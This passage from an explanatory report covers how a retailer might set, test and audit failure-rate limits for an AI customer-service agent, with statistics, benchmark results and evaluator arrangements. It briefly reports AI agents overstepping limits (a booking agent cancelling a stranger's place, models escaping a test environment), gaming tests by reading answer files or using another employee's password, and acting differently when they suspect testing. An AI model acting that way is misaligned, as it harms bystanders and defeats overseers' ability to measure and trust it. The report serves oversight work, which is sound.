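Clustering also weakens backup checks. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but as many as 10% if they missed the same actions. Anthropic's experiment suggested that people and its automated check tend to miss the same commands.

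The IEC sets conditions for treating two safety systems as independent. The systems must be physically separate, work in totally different ways and use different types of equipment. They can't share procedures for operation, maintenance or testing, or any part or service whose failure would disable both. If they fail any of these conditions, the engineers have to show by analysis that the two are independent enough. An AI check that uses the same model as the agent would fail several of the conditions. A payment limit in ordinary software comes closer to meeting them because it doesn't depend on a language model.

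The expected-cost formula ignores whether a retailer could survive a rare, very large loss. It treats one deletion that costs $4 million the same as 50,000 mistaken refunds that cost $4 million in total. A large retailer might survive either, whereas a small one could absorb the refunds over several years but go bankrupt after the deletion. A retailer can also underestimate the average loss for a single type of action if expensive mistakes are rare. If 99 out of 100 wrong account changes cost $1,000 and the other one costs $301,000, the average is $4,000. A retailer that had seen only 20 wrong changes would probably have missed the expensive kind and so would set its acceptable failure rate about four times too high.

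Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. If safety were averaged with other qualities, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score well. They tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on simulated customer-service work and another set of tasks. In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. Severe violations were rare, and the newest models broke far fewer rules overall. The retailer should expect most of the agent's errors to be in refunds, where it can tolerate them, but a low overall error rate would not mean the agent can be trusted with deletions.

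### Losses that fall on other people

The formula gives a sensible answer only if L includes everyone's losses. Suppose a wrong account change costs the retailer $200 in staff time and the customer $3,800 in stolen purchases. A retailer that counts only its own $200 would calculate a limit of 2%, twenty times as high as the 0.1% it would get by counting the full $4,000. In the gym case, Andrew lost nothing when his agent cancelled a stranger's place. If L had included only his losses, it would have been zero, and the formula would have set no limit on how often the agent could do this.

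Weighing total losses against total savings can be unfair even when every loss is counted, because a large saving for the retailer can outweigh a serious loss for a customer who gets none of the benefit. Compensation reduces the unfairness, but the customer first has to notice the error, prove it and wait for the money. At the top of its scale, HSE puts fairness first and rules out high risks to individuals even if the total benefits are larger than the costs. It weighs costs against benefits mainly in the middle of the scale.

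HSE's stricter limit for the public than for workers is a useful precedent. Workers have some say in the risks of their jobs and get paid for them, while people who live near a chemical plant may have neither advantage. Similarly, a customer who asks the retailer's agent to update an address has chosen to deal with the company, unlike another customer whose account the agent changes by mistake. The retailer could apply HSE's tenfold ratio and allow 1 wrong change in 1,000 when the error affects the customer who made the request, but only 1 in 10,000 when it affects somebody else. HSE's limits concern risks of death, so the ratio has no special authority here, but the retailer could easily justify a stricter limit to people who had no choice.

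The limit on wrongful refusals should also account for the customer's loss, because a limit based only on the retailer's costs would allow almost any number of them. The retailer should require the agent to wrongly refuse customers no more often than its careful employees do, and should count wrongful refusals even when the customer never complains.

### Limits per action, per task and per year

A failure rate means little unless the deployer specifies whether it is measured per action or per task. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in a task of n actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the simulated office jobs took a median of 22 or 41 tool calls, depending on the instructions.

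| Failure rate per action | Chance of a failure in 22 actions | Chance of a failure in 41 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 34% |

An agent that gets 99% of its actions right would therefore make a mistake in about a fifth of the shorter jobs. The real figure could be lower, because some actions can't do harm and an agent may correct an early error. It could also be higher if one mistake leads to others. An agent that a developer advertises as having a 1% error rate per action is much less reliable than one that meets a deployer's requirement that at most 1% of tasks go wrong.

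Yearly limits control the total harm, which matters most to the people exposed to it. At 10,000 requests a week, the retailer's agent handles 520,000 a year. If it can reach the deletion tool during every request, and wrongly deletes the database in one request out of a million, the retailer can expect 0.52 deletions a year. Even a one-in-a-million failure rate would therefore give this retailer about a 41% chance of a $4 million loss within a year.

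Suppose the retailer instead counted only legitimate requests for a bulk deletion. With ten of those a week, a failure rate of one in a million would produce a wrong deletion about once in 1,900 years. This count is wrong for an agent that might use the tool unprompted, because it ignores all the requests during which the agent should not delete anything.

Starting from the yearly limit and working backwards is safer. Suppose the retailer will accept no more than one accidental deletion in 1,000 years. At 520,000 requests a year, that allows about two failures per billion requests. This rate is similar to aviation's limit per flight hour, and far below the 1 in 100,000 per demand that the IEC treats as the best a single complex system can claim. No realistic test could prove that the agent meets it, so the retailer should withhold the bulk-deletion tool from the agent instead of trying to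 set a threshold for its use.

For refunds of up to $100, the retailer can use the 5% break-even rate for wrongful payments, because it bears the loss itself. At that rate, it would lose about $2.1 million a year on 26,000 wrong refunds, the same amount it would cost to review every request. It may want a lower limit if it can't afford that loss, and it should fix errors that are cheap to prevent whatever limit it sets.

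Account changes should keep their approval step until the agent gets no more than 0.1% of them wrong and makes no more than 0.01% of them to somebody else's account. At 500 account changes a week, a 0.1% failure rate means 26 wrong changes a year. If the number of changes doubles and the retailer still wants no more than 26 wrong changes a year, the limit falls to 0.05%.

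## Testing whether an agent meets the threshold

The retailer will let its agent pay small refunds alone if it wrongly pays no more than 5% of them, and change accounts alone if it gets no more than 0.1% of the changes wrong. A short trial can't show that the agent meets either limit. An agent that wrongly pays one refund in ten would still handle 20 requests without a mistake about 12% of the time. The retailer has to work out how many requests it must test to rule out a failure rate above each limit.

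### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each trial has a 1 − p chance of being clean, so n trials in a row have a (1 − p)^n chance. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

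(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To find how many clean trials a limit requires, the retailer divides 3 by the limit.

| Limit | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them from real requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of refunds wrongly paid | 60 | About an hour |
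| 0.1% of account changes wrong | 3,000 | 6 weeks |
| 0.01% of account changes made to somebody else's account | 30,000 | 60 weeks |
| One wrong deletion per million requests | 3 million | Nearly 6 years |

The 95% confidence level means that an agent with a failure rate of 5% or more would complete all 60 trials without a failure less than one time in 20. The chance that an agent that passes has a failure rate below 5% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such agents usually are.

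Good agents can also easily fail the minimum test. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of refunds, a fifth of the limit, would have a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure.

### What a failure does to the bound

One failure weakens the evidence but doesn't disqualify the agent. The bound becomes the failure rate p at which the agent would have a 5% chance of failing at most once in n trials, which is about 4.7/n instead of 3/n. After one failure in 60 trials, the retailer can rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

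| Failures allowed | Upper bound | Trials for a 5% limit | Trials for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 126 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 210 | 10,500 |

If the retailer can easily run more trials, it should choose one of the longer tests. The agent with a 1% failure rate would pass a 210-trial test that allows up to five failures about 98% of the time, while an agent at the 5% limit would still pass only about one time in 20.

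The retailer has to choose the row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 60 trials, sees one failure, and then adds 35 more trials to try to pass on the second row. Allowing this extension raises an agent's overall chance of passing from just under 5% to about 7% if its true failure rate is 5%. Extending the test after every failure raises the chance further.

Engineers often respond to a failure by changing the agent's instructions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, so any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects. The retailer should retest on new requests, since engineers who have studied the old ones may have fixed only those cases.

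The trials also need to be independent. Sixty complaints about broken kettles are weak evidence about how the agent handles late parcels or disputed gift cards, so the retailer should draw its trials at random from real requests. Repeating a request adds less evidence than testing a new one. If each request runs m times and the results for one request have a correlation of r, then n trials are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 600 requests run five times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to 1,000 independent ones, so a test with no failures supports a failure-rate limit of 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

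### Limits that testing cannot reach

A simulation could run 3 million trials in much less than six years. But somebody would have to invent millions of different, realistic situations and check what the agent did in each. At $2 a check, the checking alone would cost $6 million, which is more than the $4 million the retailer would lose if the agent deleted the database.

Engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before AI agents existed. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once.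 Combining several separately written programs would not avoid the problem, because engineers would first have to show that the programs fail independently, which takes just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a system has run for some period without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running without failure for another period of the same length. By this reasoning, an agent that has made 3,000 account changes without a mistake has about an even chance of making at least one in the next 3,000, which the retailer would get through in six weeks.

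A deployer could try to shorten the test by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose only one request in 1,000 could ever lead the agent to use the deletion tool. If the agent handled 3,000 of those requests without a failure, its failure rate among them would be at most 0.1%, and its rate across all requests at most one in a million. This is a good way to find faults, but it proves the overall rate only if the other 999 requests in every 1,000 are harmless. Few testers would have marked Andrew's request to move up a gym class waiting list as one that might lead his agent to cancel a stranger's booking. The retailer should therefore keep bulk deletion away from the agent, as it has already decided to do. A deployer that can't remove such a tool should keep requiring approval before the agent uses it.

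Testing the limit for changes to somebody else's account is also impractical, because it would take 60 weeks of trials without a failure. But if ordinary software makes the account tool accept only the logged-in customer's account number, engineers can check that rule directly, and the trials need to cover only the 0.1% limit.

### From single actions to whole jobs

Long jobs give an agent more chances to fail. If each action has a 99% chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of completing 50 actions without a failure is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

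When errors cluster in the same jobs, more jobs are clean than this formula predicts. The formula is therefore not always an upper bound, although *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) calls it one because errors can be correlated and cascade. With a 1% failure rate per action and 50 actions per job, all the failures might fall in the same 1% of jobs, which would leave 99% of jobs clean. If no job contained more than one failure, half of all jobs would be clean. If failures were independent, 61% would be clean, which is between these extremes. The formula can still be too optimistic if the deployer measured the 99% success rate per action on isolated actions, because an agent that misreads an order at the start may then get every later step wrong.

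If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, the harmful failure rate falls to 0.5% per action, and about 78% of 50-action jobs finish without a harmful error. Whether it can repair an error depends on the action, because an agent can repeat a failed search but can't take back a payment. The effect of recovery is hard to predict from single actions, so the retailer should test whole requests, from the customer's first message to the final payment or refusal.

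When an agent attempts the same task k times, researchers can measure the chance that it succeeds at least once (pass@k) or every time (pass^k). An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent run has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times. The gap is smaller when some tasks are easy for the agent and others impossible. For example, an agent that always completes four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth scores 80% on both measures.

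A programmer can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works, so one success is enough. A customer with a broken kettle gets a single run, so the retailer needs the stricter measure, which requires the agent to succeed on every run. The retailer should also calculate the chance that the agent fails at least once over many attempts, because a fraudster can keep asking. If the agent has a 1% chance of paying a false claim each time, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of being paid.

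### Does capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University carried out the most detailed study of repeated runs. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers, while GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and reading files. They ran each task five times, then ran it again with five rewordings of the instructions that included typos and abbreviations. They also introduced faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, changed the format of dates and field names, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was in its answer.

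The researchers scored the consistency of results as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, as does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency with measures of how well the agent coped with the changes and how well it predicted its own success.

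Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the results for three models of different ages.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Consistency of results | Overall reliability | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 94.9% |
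| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 93.6% |

The success rate almost quadrupled over two years, while consistency barely rose. Violations, such as charging the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, fell from about 64% of runs to 6%. Across both benchmarks, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports average success rates from 17% to 80% for the 15 models, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved mostly on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA's more open-ended questions.

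The scoring method explains part of this. It is designed to measure reliability separately from success, so a weak model that fails the same tasks every time still gets a high consistency score and has little room to improve. The test also has few airline tasks. The published percentages fit 78 runs, or three for each of 26 tasks, although the paper describes five per task. If so, Claude 3 Haiku gave mixed results on seven tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, and the difference in violations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single run. None of these models has come close to showing a failure rate of 0.1%, and a test this small could not have shown it.

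The detailed results are more useful to the retailer than the overall score. Timeouts and changed formats caused most models little trouble, but some failed more often when a request was merely reworded. Rewording cut GPT-5.2's success rate on the airline tasks by about 13% but did not reduce GPT-5.5's. The retailer should therefore test with customers' own messages, including their spelling mistakes, rather than tidy versions written by its staff. For most models, stated confidence on the airline tasks did not indicate which runs had succeeded, so a rule that sends a refund to an employee for review whenever the agent reports low confidence could miss most of the wrong refunds.

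Two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. One might always fail on gift cards, which the retailer could send to an employee, while the other fails on a different set of requests each day. Rabanser and colleagues therefore reject the objection that reliability needs no separate study because capable enough models will also be reliable. They reply that this is true only for a model that never fails. The reply is sound, but the fall in violations suggests that capability has helped a great deal in structured work like the retailer's. The objection is also a prediction about future models, and a retailer has to test its present agent whether or not that prediction is right.

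The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026, and more capable ones have appeared since. The study also used only one agent design per benchmark and relied on another AI model to identify violations. It left out deliberate attacks, so a retailer that deals with fraudsters has to test its agent against them itself. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* tested 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 52% of the tasks in all five runs, or about 60% under the most generous scoring. Toloka sells testing and training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses.

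### What long task lengths say about strict limits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

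*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported that, by October, METR had published no horizon for several newer models. It also estimated that horizons had doubled about every 129 days since 2023. If that trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 would have a 50% horizon of around 60 hours.

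Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Newer models have longer horizons at both levels, but Metavert notes that the two trends are almost parallel, so the gap between them isn't closing.

METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time a task doubles in length. GPT-5's two horizons imply a fall of about 43% per doubling. A deployer can use that figure to extend the curve to the success rates it might need.

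| Success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |
| 99.9% | About 2 seconds (extrapolated) |

The horizon at a 99% success rate is about 1/280 of the horizon at 50%. At that ratio, a model with a 60-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person up to about 13 minutes. A headline saying that an agent can do a week's work is therefore little reason to trust it with tasks where the limit is one failure in 1,000.

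The extrapolated figures are rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so shortening a task within that range may help less than METR's curve implies. The horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though the doubling time hardly changed.

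METR also defines failure differently from the retailer. It counts giving up on a programming task as a failure, whereas a retail agent that can't find an order and passes the request to an employee has done no harm. Pan and colleagues would count that as reliable behaviour. The retailer should record such handovers separately, since an agent could meet any failure limit by handing over every request.

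### Wrong answers and unrealistic tests

A test can contain errors. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists problems with 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, including incorrect answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent could therefore lose marks for handling a task correctly, or gain them for making the same mistake as the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, on which the models succeeded more often and predicted their own success better.

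Grading errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. If the retailer's graders wrongly mark one in 200 correct account changes as a mistake, a perfect agent would appear to fail about 15 times in 3,000 trials. Overlooking mistakes is more dangerous because it makes the agent look safer than it is. If graders notice a share c of the mistakes, n trials with no recorded mistakes support an upper bound of 3/(cn) on the failure rate, instead of 3/n. To support its 0.1% limit, the retailer would need 6,000 such trials if c is 50%, and about 22,000 if c is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped.

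Agents can also get the right answer in the wrong way. In GAIA, the Princeton researchers found that agents could read the answers in a file they could access or look them up on websites that had copied the test. The researchers closed these gaps before publishing their final results. METR had a similar problem with tasks of more than eight hours, and Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate on review. A retailer that grades only whether the customer got the right refund would miss an agent that issued it using another employee's password, so its graders need to see every tool call.

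Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that in METR's original 2025 study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considered more like real work. METR has since tried to make its tests harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave new results on AI research and development. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

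Refunds involve some judgement too, such as whether a photograph shows damage from the post or from a careless owner. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) partly addresses this by combining repeated runs with reworded requests and system faults, and by judging each run by the final state of the records instead of the agent's wording. Deployers can do the same with their own systems. Combining the conditions is a better test than running each one separately, since a confusing message and a slow database can easily occur together.

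### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently, perhaps more carefully, if it thinks it is being tested. That would break the rule of three's assumption that the trials resemble the work the agent will do later. Models sometimes remark during a test that they may be in one, but that alone doesn't show that they behave better as a result.

A deployer could count only the trials in which the model shows no suspicion of a test, but this shrinks the sample. If its output showed suspicion in 90% of 3,000 trials, for example, only 300 would remain. Even with no failures, those would support a limit of only 1%, ten times too high for account changes. A model can also suspect a test without writing that it does. A more convincing simulation helps somewhat, since a fictional customer with a three-message history and an order number of 12345 is easy to spot. Real requests are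 better because they contain nothing artificial.

### Trials in which the agent only proposes

The retailer can safely test the agent on real requests by blocking the actions it proposes. The agent receives a copy of each request and can look up orders and policies, but when it calls the payment tool or tries to change an account, the software records the call without executing it. Employees handle the customer as usual. Engineers often call this shadow mode.

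The employee should decide without seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise, automation bias could lead the employee to agree with the agent's mistakes, and the trial would count those mistakes as successes. A senior employee then settles every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. The senior employee should also check a random sample of the agreements, because the agent and the employee may both have misread the same policy.

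For refunds, the retailer could choose 210 requests at random over several weeks, including a sale period, and allow up to five wrongful payments. It would count wrongful refusals separately, against their own limit. Testing account changes would take longer, because the test that allows one failure needs 4,700 trials, or more than nine weeks at 500 a week. Employees would keep approving real changes throughout. If the developer replaced the underlying model in week eight, the retailer would have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applied. With a limit this strict, starting again would be safest.

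A proposal-only trial can't test everything. Because the software blocks the agent's actions, the agent never sees their consequences, and its next step may differ from what it would have done in real work. For example, if it proposes a new delivery address and then looks up the account, it will find the old address and may try again. The retailer can reduce this problem by letting the agent make changes in a separate copy of the database. A harder problem is that customers reply to what the employee wrote, not to the agent's questions. The trial will also miss fraudsters who change their methods once they learn that software decides their claims, and the retailer can measure this effect only after launch.

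## Audits, monitoring and withdrawal of permission

Evidence from a trial starts to go out of date as soon as the agent goes live, because fraudsters learn how it decides and the developer eventually replaces the model. The retailer therefore has to keep measuring the failure rate, and decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the agent's permission. Somebody outside the team that runs the agent also has to check the measurements, because that team has a stake in the agent passing.

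### What an auditor has to see

An audit works best when it tests a definite claim, such as "the agent gets no more than 0.1% of account changes wrong". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach for outside checks on AI developers, though Apollo carries out such checks and so has an interest in how they develop. To test the retailer's claim, an auditor needs:

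- the list of actions the agent can take, with the tier of each and the reasons for it
- the threshold for each tier, the test results, and the dates of both
- a complete log of the agent's actions and permissions
- a sample of real cases
- a record of incidents, including how somebody discovered each one
- a record of every change to the model, the instructions and the tools

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic task under EU law is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The auditor should compare this inventory with the credentials the agent actually holds, since the inventory would omit any login the provider had forgotten. The auditor can tell from the dates whether the retailer set its threshold before it saw the results.

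A log entry for an account change should record the customer's message, the old and new details, the credential the agent used, the version of the model and instructions, and whether a person or another system reviewed the action. Ordinary software should write the entry, because an agent's account of its work can be false, and the agent should not be able to edit it. The log also has to include actions that caused no problems, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, incident reports give no failure rate without a record of how much the system was used. Ten wrong changes would be twice the retailer's limit if the agent had made 5,000 changes, but well within it if the agent had made 50,000.

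The auditor should choose the sample of real cases, since the agent's own team might pick favourable ones. Even a random sample of a few hundred cases is too small to confirm that the agent meets a 0.1% failure limit, so an auditor with a few days would do better to check how the retailer produced its own evidence. For example, the auditor could add 50 wrong changes to the cases the retailer's graders are about to mark and count how many they miss.

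### Who does the audit

| Auditor | Access | Right to publish | Conflict of interest or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's own staff | Everything | Only what managers allow | Their employer wants the agent to pass |
| A paid certifier | Documents and interviews, sometimes tests of the agent | Usually just the certificate | The company it checks chooses and pays it |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its findings, minus what Anthropic redacts | Access is voluntary, and some METR staff have close ties to AI companies |
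| Four assessors at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Findings, with limits that vary by assessor | OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Varies, but trade secrets usually stay confidential | Often short of staff and expertise |

The retailer's own staff can do the audit cheaply. They should report to the board, as internal auditors at banks do, not to the managers whose project they are checking. But customers can't tell a thorough internal audit from a lenient one, which is one reason companies pay for certificates.

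ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including whether it has assigned responsibilities and assessed risks. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year. The standard sets no maximum failure rate, so a certified company could still run an agent that gets 1% of account changes wrong. AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is designed for agents and requires technical tests at least every quarter. AIUC-1 is closer to what the retailer needs, although the company also sells insurance for agents.

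The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but appears to have published no final standard for agents by early December. Pan and colleagues describe other NIST work, an initial public draft called TEVV-Athlon. It divides evaluation into four stages: setting objectives, designing an evaluation for the context, measuring, and questioning the evidence. A deployer could use it to plan an audit.

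Auditors have a serious conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A trade association could run a similar scheme for AI agents by collecting the fees and assigning the certifiers itself.

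### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer's offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss risks that arise earlier in development and risks that depend on the controls around the model. Its main example is the incident in which OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

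In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit that measures agents' task lengths. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

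A company's power to redact an audit can make the findings hard for others to verify. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His request is reasonable, because commercial sensitivity is a much weaker argument against letting a second independent reader check the evidence than against publishing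 it. Redactions do not always do this much damage. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions.

A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. Gyges's reasons were that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants, and that METR has social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from a financial audit. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and that it shares a building with some of the companies' staff. METR runs on donations, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. The objection that Anthropic can take back METR's authority is hard to answer, but METR has shown some willingness to criticise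 Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also disclose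 which requests for access OpenAI refused.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers inspect their models, which Mowshowitz thought looked like contract work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over a whistleblower's evidence.

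Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but the comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers, which prevent a bank from sending them home. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, has no power to compel a test. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute, though according to White's letter the company still works with it. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and logs and, if other checks prove insufficient, its source code.

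None of these evaluators will examine how the retailer has set up its refund agent. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that testing the model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. The retailer can use a developer's audit as evidence about the model, but still has to audit its own tools, instructions and limits.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

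Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the EU market, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment and credit, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. A biometric system needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess itself. AI built into a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside body.

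One of the act's recitals presents self-assessment as an arrangement for the initial phase, justified partly by professional certifiers' limited experience in this field. That was a fair description when the act passed, but self-assessment lets a provider of hiring agents set its own threshold, test its own system and declare that the system passed. The main protection is that a regulator may later request the provider's documentation.

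High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The provider must write a monitoring plan and collect data on how the system performs once customers are using it. Nannini and colleagues list ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on logging, among the standards that may fill in the details. These requirements will not bind the retailer's refund agent, but six months is a useful minimum for keeping logs. The retailer might keep them longer, because a customer who seldom orders may not discover a wrong address for more than six months.

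### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some of the best evidence on whether a legal duty to audit AI works. Since July 2023 the city has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is being used.

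In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that gives a manager the final decision can often conclude that the law doesn't apply. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

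The state comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

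These results are evidence against a mandate that employers can easily escape and that relies on complaints from people who rarely know a tool was used to assess them. They are weak evidence about the value of the audits themselves. A better law for agents would apply based on something outsiders can observe, such as whether software can make payments or close accounts without approval. It would also require companies to register any exemption they claim and set a consequence for failing an audit. Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool whose audit shows bias, though other discrimination laws still apply.

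### Widening permission in stages

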